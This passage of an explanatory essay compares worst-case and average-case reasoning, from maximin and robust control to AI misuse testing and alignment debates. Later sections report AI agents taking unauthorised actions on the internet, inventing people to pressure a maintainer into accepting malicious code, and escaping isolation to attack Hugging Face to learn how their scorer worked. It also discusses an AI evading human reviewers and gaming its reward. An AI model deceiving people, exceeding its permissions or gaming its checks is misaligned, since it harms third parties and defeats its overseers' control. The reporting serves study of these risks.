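Here *f* is the option, *u* is utility and *E*ₚ is the average under distribution *P*. If she thinks that between 30 and 70 of the balls in urn B are black, and utility is proportional to money, a bet on either colour there is worth $30 to her, while a bet on urn A is worth $50. A bet on urn B would also be worth $50 if she chose the colour by tossing a fair coin, because she would then win half the time whatever the urn contains. The formula gives ordinary expected utility when *C* contains only one distribution, and maximin when *C* contains every possible distribution.

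The imaginary bank that could repair its cash machines for £2 million or risk losing £10 million should base its decision on the highest probability in the set. If its advisers' estimates of the chance that thieves will learn the trick range from 5 to 15 per cent, the worst average loss from leaving the flaw is about £1.5 million, so the bank should leave it. If the estimates go up to 30 per cent, the loss is about £3 million and the bank should pay for the repair. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone whose choices satisfy certain conditions behaves as if she had such a set, but their proof doesn't determine which estimates the bank should include.

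Computer scientists arrived at much the same formula. In *Beyond Worst-Case Analysis*, Roughgarden describes "hybrid models" that judge an algorithm by its average performance under the worst distribution in a known set. He counts smoothed analysis as one of these models, in which each problem the adversary might choose has its own distribution.

Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, both Nobel laureates in economics, took another approach, borrowed from engineers who design controls for machines they can't model exactly. Their decision-maker has one trusted model, *q*, but fears that it is slightly wrong. She considers every alternative *p* and applies a penalty that grows with its distance from *q*:

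*V*(*f*) = min over *p* of {*E*ₚ[*u*(*f*)] + λ*R*(*p*‖*q*)}

*R*(*p*‖*q*) is the relative entropy, the average of log(*p*/*q*) under *p*. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. The number λ measures her confidence in *q*. If λ is very large, she trusts *q*, and as λ gets smaller, she takes models further from *q* seriously.

Suppose that, under the bank's trusted model, thieves have a 10 per cent chance of learning the trick. The average loss from leaving the flaw is then about £1.02 million. With λ = 10 (and utility in millions of pounds), the alternative that does the most damage after subtracting the penalty is a 23 per cent chance that thieves learn the trick. The bank treats the flaw like a certain loss of £1.6 million, so it leaves the flaw alone. With λ = 5, that alternative is a 45 per cent chance and the equivalent loss is £2.5 million, so the bank pays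 for the repair.

Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, relate this approach to Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule and to zero-sum games, in which an imaginary opponent picks the damaging model. But the two rules can express different doubts. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, separate uncertainty about which of several models is right from the fear that all of them are wrong. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, cover both at once by measuring the distance from *p* to the nearest model in a set *Q*:

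*V*(*f*) = min over *p* of {*E*ₚ[*u*(*f*)] + λ × min over *q* in *Q* of *R*(*p*‖*q*)}

If λ is infinite, only the models in *Q* count, and the formula becomes Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. If *Q* contains a single model, the formula becomes Hansen and Sargent's.

The penalty keeps the rule from considering any event that *q* treats as impossible, because relative entropy is infinite for any *p* that gives such an event some chance. If the bank's model gives no chance to a customer owning a card encoder, no value of λ will make the bank prepare for one. The rule therefore protects people only against misjudging the odds of events they have thought of.

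A more recent proposal uses the two standards in turn. Mishra, Patil and Pavan (2026), in *Robust Procurement*, imagine an official who trusts her model but needs approval from a sceptical superior. She first shortlists the contracts with the best worst-case guarantee, then picks the one with the highest average result under her own model. In Hartline's example, only a price of £1 would make the shortlist. Mishra and colleagues therefore also consider a looser version that admits any contract that keeps at least a given fraction of the best guarantee. If that fraction is half, a seller who believes the buyer would pay £60 can charge £1 half the time and £60 the other half. She then expects £30.50 on average, and her average can never fall below 50p.

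### Harsanyi against Rawls

The best-known dispute about maximin was over principles for whole societies. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their position in it. He thought they would first secure equal basic liberties, and then accept inequalities only if these made the worst-off group as well off as possible. He supported this by comparing their choice to one made under maximin.

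John Harsanyi, the economist who favoured maximin for his "unprofitable" games, had used the same thought experiment in the 1950s and reached a different conclusion. He argued that someone who doesn't know her position should assume she is equally likely to be anyone, and so choose the society with the highest average utility.

In 1975 Harsanyi published an attack on Rawls's use of maximin. He imagined a New Yorker choosing between a tedious, badly paid job in the city and a much better one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying, and the plane might crash. Maximin requires staying in New York, however small the chance of a crash. Harsanyi added that anyone who took the rule seriously could never cross a street. He thought following maximin amounted to acting as if the worst result were practically certain.

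To illustrate his objection, suppose that in one society 99 per cent of people have a utility of 100 and the rest have 10, while in another everyone has 11. Maximin ranks the second society higher, although its average utility is 11 and the first society's is 99.1. Someone using Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule would agree only if her set of probability distributions included one that gave her a chance of about 99 per cent or more of being in the first society's worst-off 1 per cent.

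Rawls had never recommended maximin for everyday decisions. He wrote in his book that the rule was generally unsuitable and made sense only under three unusual conditions. The chooser must have good reason to distrust any estimate of the probabilities, she must care little about gaining more than the minimum she can be sure of, and the alternatives must include results she could hardly accept. Rawls thought that the choice of a society's basic principles came close to meeting these conditions. In 1974, after objections like Harsanyi's, he wrote that his principle was meant for the basic structure of society and not for small-scale decisions such as how a doctor should treat her patients. He also argued that the parties must be able to keep their agreement whatever position they turn out to have, so they can't risk ending up in a position they would find intolerable. Harsanyi replied that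 it would be strange if basic moral principles changed with the number of people involved.

The flight to Chicago doesn't meet Rawls's conditions, since airlines have good accident records and the better job matters a lot to the traveller. But the conditions also bring Rawls closer to Harsanyi than either man suggested. If gains above the minimum matter little and results below it are intolerable, utility should already reflect this, and choosing by average utility will often lead to the cautious choice too. Rawls and Harsanyi still disagree about whether someone who knows nothing about her position should treat every position as equally likely. Rawls later wrote that his argument for helping the worst-off did not depend on the maximin rule, although the two are similar.

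### When extreme outcomes dominate the average

An average can be as alarming as a worst case. In 2009 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman proved what he called the dismal theorem while studying how much to spend on preventing climate change.

A simplified version uses two assumptions. The first is that an extra pound becomes four times as valuable each time people's consumption halves, which is within the range that economists commonly use. The second is that there is a two-thirds chance that future consumption will be the same as today's, and that each further halving is one third as likely as the one before. How much should people give up today to provide one certain extra pound in the future? The answer is the average value of that future pound:

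⅔ × [1 + 4/3 + (4/3)² + (4/3)³ + …]

This sum grows without limit. Each further halving is a third as likely as the one before but makes the pound four times as valuable, so the least likely disasters contribute most. If each halving were instead one tenth as likely as the one before, the sum would be 0.9 × [1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + …] = 1.5, and people should give up £1.50.

Weitzman argued that ignorance tends to produce fat-tailed distributions. If scientists knew the exact spread of a bell curve, they could treat results far from its centre as practically impossible. When they have to estimate the spread from limited data, they can't rule out that it is much wider than it looks, so the probability of extreme results falls far more slowly with distance from the centre. Learning more about the climate would help, but in his model no finite amount of data would remove the problem.

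William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, replied that the theorem holds only if the probabilities of disaster shrink slowly enough and the value of an extra pound rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. In the example, if the pound only doubled in value with each halving, the sum would be 2. Nordhaus thought the second assumption had absurd consequences, because a society that accepted it would pay almost anything to avoid a tiny chance of being wiped out by an asteroid, whereas people accept small risks of death for modest rewards. He added that a climate catastrophe would require both bad luck with the physics and a failure by governments to respond as the evidence came in.

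Weitzman accepted that the answer can't literally be infinite, because there must be some limit to how much people would pay to avoid a catastrophe, but he pointed out that the result then depends heavily on that limit. If consumption in the example can fall by at most ten halvings, to about a thousandth of today's level, people should give up £51 for the future pound. If it can fall by twenty halvings, they should give up £944, even though the chance of it falling by more than ten is less than one in 170,000. Economists who include human extinction from AI in a cost-benefit model have to choose a similar limit. Past data can't settle the choice, because no economy on record has lost 99.9 per cent of its consumption.

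## Testing AI models for misuse by the strongest attacker or the average user

Before releasing an AI model, a company can ask how much harm a skilled and determined attacker could do with it, which is the worst case under a stated threat model. It can also ask how much better ordinary people do, on average, at a dangerous task with the model than with the tools they already have, a difference researchers call uplift. A model can look alarming by one standard and fairly harmless by the other.

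### What a well-funded attacker could get

In August 2025 OpenAI was deciding whether to release gpt-oss, a model with open weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model privately and train it further, and the company can't take them back. Developers had usually tested such models by measuring how often they refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, objected that this tests the released version, but a determined attacker would alter the model first.

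The OpenAI team therefore trained its own versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and kept them private. The team assumed an attacker who has technical expertise and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The altered model scored higher than the experts, who got about 20 per cent.

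On most of the other tests, the altered model did worse than o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its High danger level. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. In hacking, the altered model couldn't get through any of five simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could do in biology but would not significantly advance the frontier, and OpenAI released it.

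The phrase "worst case" overstates what this testing can establish. A cryptographer's reduction covers every efficient attacker, but Wallace and colleagues could report only the best result that one team achieved. They acknowledged that more training data or better tools might have drawn stronger capabilities from the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, treats any single round of such testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Such a result can therefore show that a model is dangerous, but not that it is safe.

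### What novices gain

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI models help ordinary users. Its 153 participants had little laboratory experience and were not taught any biology. They spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. A randomly chosen half had only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

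Five of the 76 people who had only the internet (6.6 per cent) completed all three core tasks, as did four of the 77 who also had the models (5.2 per cent).

This is weak evidence that the models made no difference. Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting success rates of about 19 per cent without the models and 40 per cent with them. So few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a large effect. If the models had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6 per cent to about 12 per cent, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting it.

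There were also signs that the models helped. People who had them were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69 per cent of them grew cells, against 55 per cent of the others. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that a novice with a model was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have made success a quarter less likely or more than two and a half times as likely. The estimate is also rough because the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results.

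*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on biology problems that people can solve at a computer. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The effect in Hong and colleagues' trial was probably smaller partly because laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups in that trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

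Zhang and colleagues also found that the models alone often did better than the novices using them. Someone more skilled might therefore get more out of the models than the novices did, so the novices' average result is weak evidence of what the strongest attacker could do. Hong and colleagues likewise warned against using their own results as a worst-case estimate.

A small trial can also easily miss effects that occur in only a few people. Suppose a model would make one novice in 1,000 capable of something dangerous and make no difference to the rest. A trial of 77 novices would have about a 7 per cent chance of including even one such person. Ten million novice users would include about 10,000 of them, though few would want to hurt anyone.

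Wallace and colleagues tested what the model could do on a set of problems, but not whether anyone could use its answers in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues tested laboratory work but left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Neither study estimated how many people would try to misuse a model.

The number of malicious novices can decide which test matters more. If 1,000 of them try each year, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of success, a model that multiplies their chances by 1.4 raises the expected number of successes from 0.1 to 0.14. If the same model raises one expert group's chance from 5 to 20 per cent, it adds 0.15, nearly four times what it adds through the novices. With 10,000 novices, however, the model would add 0.4 successes through them, and the average user would be the bigger worry.

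### One network, ten attempts

The same results can look very different depending on who the attacker is. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that it had tested the new Anthropic model on a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. On average, it completed 22 steps.

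A typical attempt therefore failed. But a company defending a network wants to know whether an attacker who keeps trying will eventually get in. If each attempt independently has a 30 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent.

Whether the attempts are independent depends on why they fail. All ten were against the same network and only some succeeded, so luck played some part and trying again should help. Across different networks, a 30 per cent success rate could mean that the model always succeeds against three networks in ten and never against the other seven, in which case repeated attempts would not help. It could also mean that the model has a 60 per cent chance against half of all networks and no chance against the rest.

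Wallace and colleagues used a formula that allows for attempts that tend to fail in the same way. If *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α)

When α is 1, the attempts are independent, and when it is less than 1, each extra attempt adds less than an independent one would.

A failed attempt can also alert the defenders. Suppose the attacker has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding on his first attempt, and each failure has a 50 per cent chance of getting him locked out. The chance that he fails the first time and can try again is then only 35 per cent (0.7 × 0.5).

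| Assumption, with a 30% chance on the first attempt | Chance of success within five attempts |
|---|---|
| Attempts are independent | 83% |
| Attempts tend to fail in the same way (α = 0.5) | 55% |
| Half of networks can be beaten 60% of the time, the rest never | 49% |
| Each failure has an even chance of ending the attack | 46% |
| Three networks in ten can always be beaten, the rest never | 30% |

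The institute's network had no active defenders, and Mythos Preview wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their altered gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each problem to solve three quarters of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. They thought a well-funded attacker might manage that many in private, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

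Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the 30 per cent success rate precisely. Three successes would be reasonably consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent. The chance of at least one success in five independent attempts would then be anywhere from 29 per cent to more than 99 per cent. The institute also stopped each attempt after 100 million tokens (short pieces of text), when performance was still improving, so an attacker with a larger token budget might do better.

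A newer version of Mythos Preview soon did better. It completed the same network in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10, according to the institute's report quoted in Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the first network in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Today. Completing the second network is better evidence of progress than the increase from three successes to six on the first, since two equally good models that each succeed about half the time would differ by at least three successes in about a quarter of such comparisons.

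Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes the sceptics' reply that GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet its launch had not led to a catastrophe. This argument resembles the industry's reply to the chip-and-PIN researchers. The lack of a catastrophe in the weeks after a launch is some evidence about how often people attempt serious attacks and how well defences hold. But many weaknesses go unused because exploiting them isn't profitable, and that could change if attacks become cheaper.

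### When a danger can't be ruled out

A company often has to act before its tests are finished. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards even during development for models that reach Critical, the level above High. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

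On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then in development, had reached this level. Although its results were still preliminary, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls.

By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra met the threshold. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it reported that the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI released Astra two days later with stronger safeguards, which were also meant to stop the model from acting outside its instructions. Only a small group of testers got access to the most advanced hacking abilities.

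The phrase "cannot rule out" shifts the burden of proof. A company using this standard takes precautions until tests show that a model is not dangerous, so it takes them even when the evidence is unclear. If it waited for tests to show danger, it would carry on as usual with the same evidence.

An economist could defend the stricter rule without maximin. Suppose a pause costs $100 million, and continuing without the new controls would cost $2 billion on average if the model is dangerous. The pause is then worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 5 per cent. Maximin would require the company to pause however small that chance was, and no test could reduce it to zero.

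It can be hard to show that a model's success rate is below a low threshold. If Mythos Preview had failed all ten attempts at the institute's network, its true success rate could still have been as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. An attacker with that rate would have a 78 per cent chance of getting in within five independent attempts. It would take about 300 failures in a row to lower that upper limit to 1 per cent, and the result would apply only to one network and one way of using the model.

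Herley's complaint about claims that no observation can refute applies here, because a company that demanded certainty could never release anything. OpenAI doesn't demand it, since it concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High. Its framework sets some test scores in advance as warning signs, but leaves the conclusion to the judgement of an internal advisory group and the company's leaders. The strictness of the rule in practice therefore depends on how much evidence they require.

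The early caution seems justified in Astra's case, because OpenAI later judged the model dangerous enough to need the controls. One case isn't enough to establish how often the rule will cause a false alarm. OpenAI was also judging its own product, though Irregular, an outside security company, found a large improvement too. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate on one set of tests rose from 27 to 59 per cent, and that Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges in another set at least once. The second result is closer to what a persistent attacker cares about. But most of Irregular's medium and hard challenges on real systems remained unsolved.

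OpenAI also responded less strictly to a suspected danger than its framework requires for a confirmed one. The 2025 framework calls for the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, but in August OpenAI paused only part of its work on Astra. Google DeepMind (2025) has a similar policy of applying some protections before a model reaches the company's danger thresholds.

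A test of the strongest attacker doesn't measure how safeguards affect other users. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including work by people defending their own systems. Developers can reduce this problem by choosing who gets access. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that, according to OpenAI, the company's researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser that Mozilla classed as high severity. Vetting customers requires predicting how they will behave, so reasoning about incentives can still be useful for a model rated Critical.

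### Compared with what?

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued for judging an open model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what existing technology makes possible. If a model only repeats instructions that anyone can find in a library, withholding it prevents very little harm. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found too little evidence to say how much risk open models added.

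Their method borrows from both disciplines. An analyst starts with a threat model, as a security engineer would, then works out what risk and defences already exist without open models. Next, she estimates how much risk the release would add and how hard that risk would be to defend against, and states her assumptions and uncertainty. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked both kinds of question, first whether attackers could bring the model up to High, and then whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

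One reply to the marginal-risk argument is that attackers choose the best tool they can get, so a small average gain for ordinary users is little reassurance if the model is the best one available for a particular crime. The same reasoning can favour release if attackers already have better tools for every purpose, because a new model then adds almost nothing for them, even if it is dangerous in absolute terms.

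Comparing overall scores can hide what an attacker gains by using two models together. Suppose a crime has two steps. An existing model succeeds at the first 90 per cent of the time and at the second 10 per cent, while a new model has the reverse success rates. Each completes both steps 9 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.1), so the new model appears to add nothing. But an attacker who uses each model for the step it does well succeeds 81 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Zhang and colleagues let their novices use several models partly because malicious users could do the same.

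The comparison also depends on its starting point. If each new open model is 5 per cent more capable than the last, each release looks like a small change, but ten releases raise capability by 63 per cent. Wallace and colleagues warned about this and recommended considering absolute risk as well. OpenAI's High threshold for biology partly avoids the problem by comparing a model with the tools available in 2021, so later releases don't raise the baseline.

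Marginal risk can also become a problem of equilibrium, because the risk a release adds depends on what other companies release. If two companies have equally dangerous models and each expects the other to release, each can truthfully say that its own release will add almost no risk, and both release. By the same reasoning, both would hold back if each expected the other to. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. It may do so only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. These conditions limit a race to the bottom, but a competitor's release can still lead OpenAI to lower its safeguards.

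*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), published more than two years after Kapoor and colleagues' paper, reports that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools. It adds that a comparison on the day of release can't show how much harm an open model will eventually do, because people can keep modifying it. It recommends deciding in advance which changes should trigger a new evaluation.

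## Whether a trained AI system should be treated as an adversary

A person who uses an AI model to break into a network is clearly an adversary, but people disagree about whether the model itself can be one. AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and a misaligned system pursues other goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that alignment needs the security mindset, because a capable system will search for outcomes its designers missed, and some of those will be disastrous.

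A machine can search for weaknesses in its objective without being hostile. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for its score, which it earned by hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared, and it never finished the race. The designers had assumed that a high score would mean a good race, which is roughly true when people play.

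In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the sequel to his dialogue between Coral and Amber, Yudkowsky describes where he thinks ordinary care isn't enough. Coral says that a careful programmer can protect a simple internet service fairly well by using standard software that professionals have already checked. She is much more pessimistic about a complicated new system that must withstand an intelligent search for its weaknesses, because nobody has yet worked out good practice for it. But she accepts that if software handles no money, holds no valuable data and can't hurt anyone, its makers may sensibly fix faults as they appear.

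### Reasons for assuming the worst

In 2021 Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, noticed that he had been confusing several reasons for assuming the worst, and he separated them in the post *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*.

One reason is that something is optimising against you. Shlegeris imagines ten clever people who check a misaligned AI's proposed actions for hidden dangers. Suppose they catch 999 of every 1,000 harmful plans. If the AI proposed harmful plans at random, they would almost certainly catch the first one. But if it could think of 10,000 such plans and predict how the reviewers would react, it would find about ten that they would miss, and it would need to propose only one. As with Coral's rare harmful inputs, the rarity of these plans doesn't protect anyone if the system can find them. Shlegeris thinks Yudkowsky is basically right about such cases.

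Another reason to treat a trained AI system as an adversary is that most of the systems training could produce are misaligned. Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that training can produce a deceptive AI in more ways than it can produce a reliably aligned one. Shlegeris points out that this is a claim about proportions. If half of the systems that training might produce were aligned, people would have an even chance of getting one. Someone who finds the danger far-fetched is therefore disputing the estimated proportion, and the two sides should argue about that.

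Researchers may also assume the worst because they want a solution that works in general. The inventors of public-key cryptography asked how two people could communicate privately if an eavesdropper read every message. They assumed this without believing that someone was always listening, because a method that works against a constant eavesdropper also works against an occasional one. Some alignment researchers likewise assume that they will have no tools for examining a model's internals, because they want a method that doesn't depend on such tools. The approach fails if the assumption makes the problem impossible to solve, as it did for some of the calculations that Garay and colleagues studied.

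Shlegeris adds that a plan can have many unlikely ways to fail. He doesn't expect terrorists to infiltrate the staff who label an AI's training data, but he can think of perhaps 100 dangers that are about as plausible. If each independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is nearly 10 per cent.

His colleague Mary Phuong suggested asking separately whether things will go badly and whether to focus on the scenarios where they do. A researcher who thinks disaster is unlikely can still spend her career trying to prevent it.

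### Where effort counts most

The case for concentrating on bad worlds depends on how much difference the work would make there. Let *x* be the amount of progress people have made on alignment minus the difficulty of the problem, in suitable units. Shlegeris suggests that the chance of success might follow a logistic curve:

*P* = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

A small amount of extra progress then raises *P*, the chance of success, at a rate of *P*(1 − *P*). That rate is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 when *P* is 50 per cent and 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 when *P* is 1 per cent, so the same work raises *P* about 25 times as much in the first case. The curve is symmetrical, so extra work also adds little when success is already 99 per cent likely.

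Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that alignment is easy, with a 1 per cent risk of disaster, and a 10 per cent chance that it is hard, with a 50 per cent risk. The overall risk is then about 6 per cent. Per unit of progress, a project that helps only if alignment is easy is worth 0.9 × 0.0099, or about 0.009, while one that helps only if alignment is hard is worth 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.025. She should choose the second project unless she thinks the chance that alignment is hard is below about 4 per cent.

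This is an expected-value calculation rather than pessimism. Someone applying maximin would worry most about a world where disaster was 99 per cent likely, but the curve implies that work there achieves as little as work in the easy world. Shlegeris says that people who think disaster is more likely than not should aim their work at worlds that are better than they expect.

Coral uses the same curve to explain why she won't advise a badly run company that is building drones that buy and sell goods. She puts the odds against the company making them secure at 1,000,000 to 1. Good advice might improve those odds fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, which would raise the chance of success by about four in a million. The same fivefold improvement would raise a 15 per cent chance to about 47 per cent.

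The figure of 25 depends on the shape of the curve, and nobody has data on that shape. If the chance of success followed a cumulative bell curve, the ratio would be about 15. If every unit of progress raised the chance of success by the same amount, there would be no reason to favour any particular world.

### Training and the trained system

Developers train a model by adjusting its weights in many small steps, each meant to improve its score on a set of examples. Shlegeris wrote his post after noticing that he had mistakenly been treating this process as an opponent. A misaligned AI would look for any remaining way past its developers' tests, so blocking most of those ways achieves little. The training process isn't trying to hurt anyone, so if dangerous models are possible but rare, the risk depends on how rarely training produces them.

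Suppose a company trains and tests new models until one passes. The test catches nine misaligned models out of ten and never rejects an aligned one. If one training run in five produces a misaligned model, the chance that the first model to pass is misaligned is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.8), or about 2.4 per cent. If nine runs in ten do, the chance is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.1), or about 47 per cent. How much a pass should reassure the company therefore depends on how often training produces misaligned models, even when no model is trying to evade the test.

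Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, used this distinction to argue against Yudkowsky in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). He asked why intuitions from computer security should predict which alignment research will be difficult or useful. Most fields are unlike computer security, and Pope noted that people don't raise children with a security mindset. In the discussion that followed, he argued that the laws governing how training works are not "thinking back". He agreed that a misaligned AI would think back, and that the security mindset would then be appropriate, but he thought the important question was how to avoid creating such an AI.

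Pope also thought that training had become better at producing what developers want. He cited an experiment in which researchers trained versions of RoBERTa, a language model, on examples that fitted both a superficial pattern and a grammatical rule. Versions pretrained on little text tended to learn the superficial pattern, while those pretrained on far more tended to learn the rule.

One reply is that training is still a search for a model that scores well, and it keeps whatever it finds, as the boat-racing program's designers discovered. Developers therefore have to ask before training what else could earn a high score, much as they would ask how a design could fail. Both sides in that discussion accepted that training is neutral. They disagreed, again, about a proportion, namely how many of the combinations of scoring rule and training data would produce an aligned system.

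Developers can also weaken their own tests by rewarding models for passing them. If the company in the example did this, training might adjust the misaligned models until they all passed, which would raise the chance of ending up with a misaligned model from 2.4 per cent to 20 per cent. The company's engineers would need to foresee this problem even though, as Pope rightly says, nobody would be working against them.

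Other sceptics say that alignment researchers have borrowed only half of the security profession's habits. Security people often expect anyone who claims to have found a flaw to produce a working demonstration, as when Hoffman wanted a practical attack on MD5 before everyone abandoned it. That expectation discourages people from listing everything that could go wrong and then taking credit for the few that come true. It would also have led people to doubt many alignment warnings in 2023, when most of the evidence came from small experiments.

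Security people don't always wait for a demonstration, though. Mozilla treats some crashes in its Firefox browser as security flaws even if nobody has exploited them, because attackers have exploited many similar ones. In 2006 cryptographers held a conference on codes that could withstand quantum computers, when the best demonstration of the relevant method had factored the number 15. It seems reasonable to ask someone who claims a particular flaw exists to demonstrate it. But a designer who claims a new system has no serious flaws also needs evidence, and the lack of a known attack provides little.

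### Ten runs out of 122

By the summer of 2026, there were examples of AI systems acting without authorisation. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute ran 122 times on simulated networks, using seven models. In 10 of the runs, or about 8 per cent, an agent (a model working by itself over many steps) took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both in a single run.

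| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The 8 per cent average therefore describes none of the models well. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and this may have raised the average.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure a maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

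Someone planning similar tests could use the rate. If each run had an independent 8 per cent chance of an unauthorised action, the chance of seeing at least one such action across 20 runs would be about 82 per cent. But the rate counts a harmless action and an attack on a software project equally. The worst incident is a better guide to what the tester's safeguards have to stop. It also shows that this behaviour is possible, which an average of earlier, milder cases could not have shown.

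Neither figure applies directly to ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. In some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the exercise as intended, though agents also misbehaved in runs without that mistake. AISI can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or to what extent the agents thought they were in a fictional test.

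According to AISI, the agents took these actions to complete the exercise, and the deception was a by-product. Those actions are enough to make the agents adversaries in the security sense, whether or not they meant any harm. AISI now advises assuming that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions, and containing it in ways that don't depend on its compliance.

### What the Hugging Face agents sought

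A larger incident had begun earlier that month. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another began exchanging messages. Around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) tried to find out why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning.

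The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them and fail anyone who had cheated, so they wanted to know how the scorer worked. OpenAI hadn't included such a check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. Cotra admits in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had expected the more obvious explanation, that the agents wanted to steal the answers.

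Wijk and colleagues looked at the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack when recruitment peaked. Of these, 97 mentioned getting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 mentioned finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 mentioned obtaining shared equipment or credentials. Most agents had several motives. Understanding the scorer seemed to be the main one for about 60 of them, and finding solutions or records for about 30.

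These figures are rough. The investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and had no time to check its classifications carefully. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out some of what produced its behaviour.

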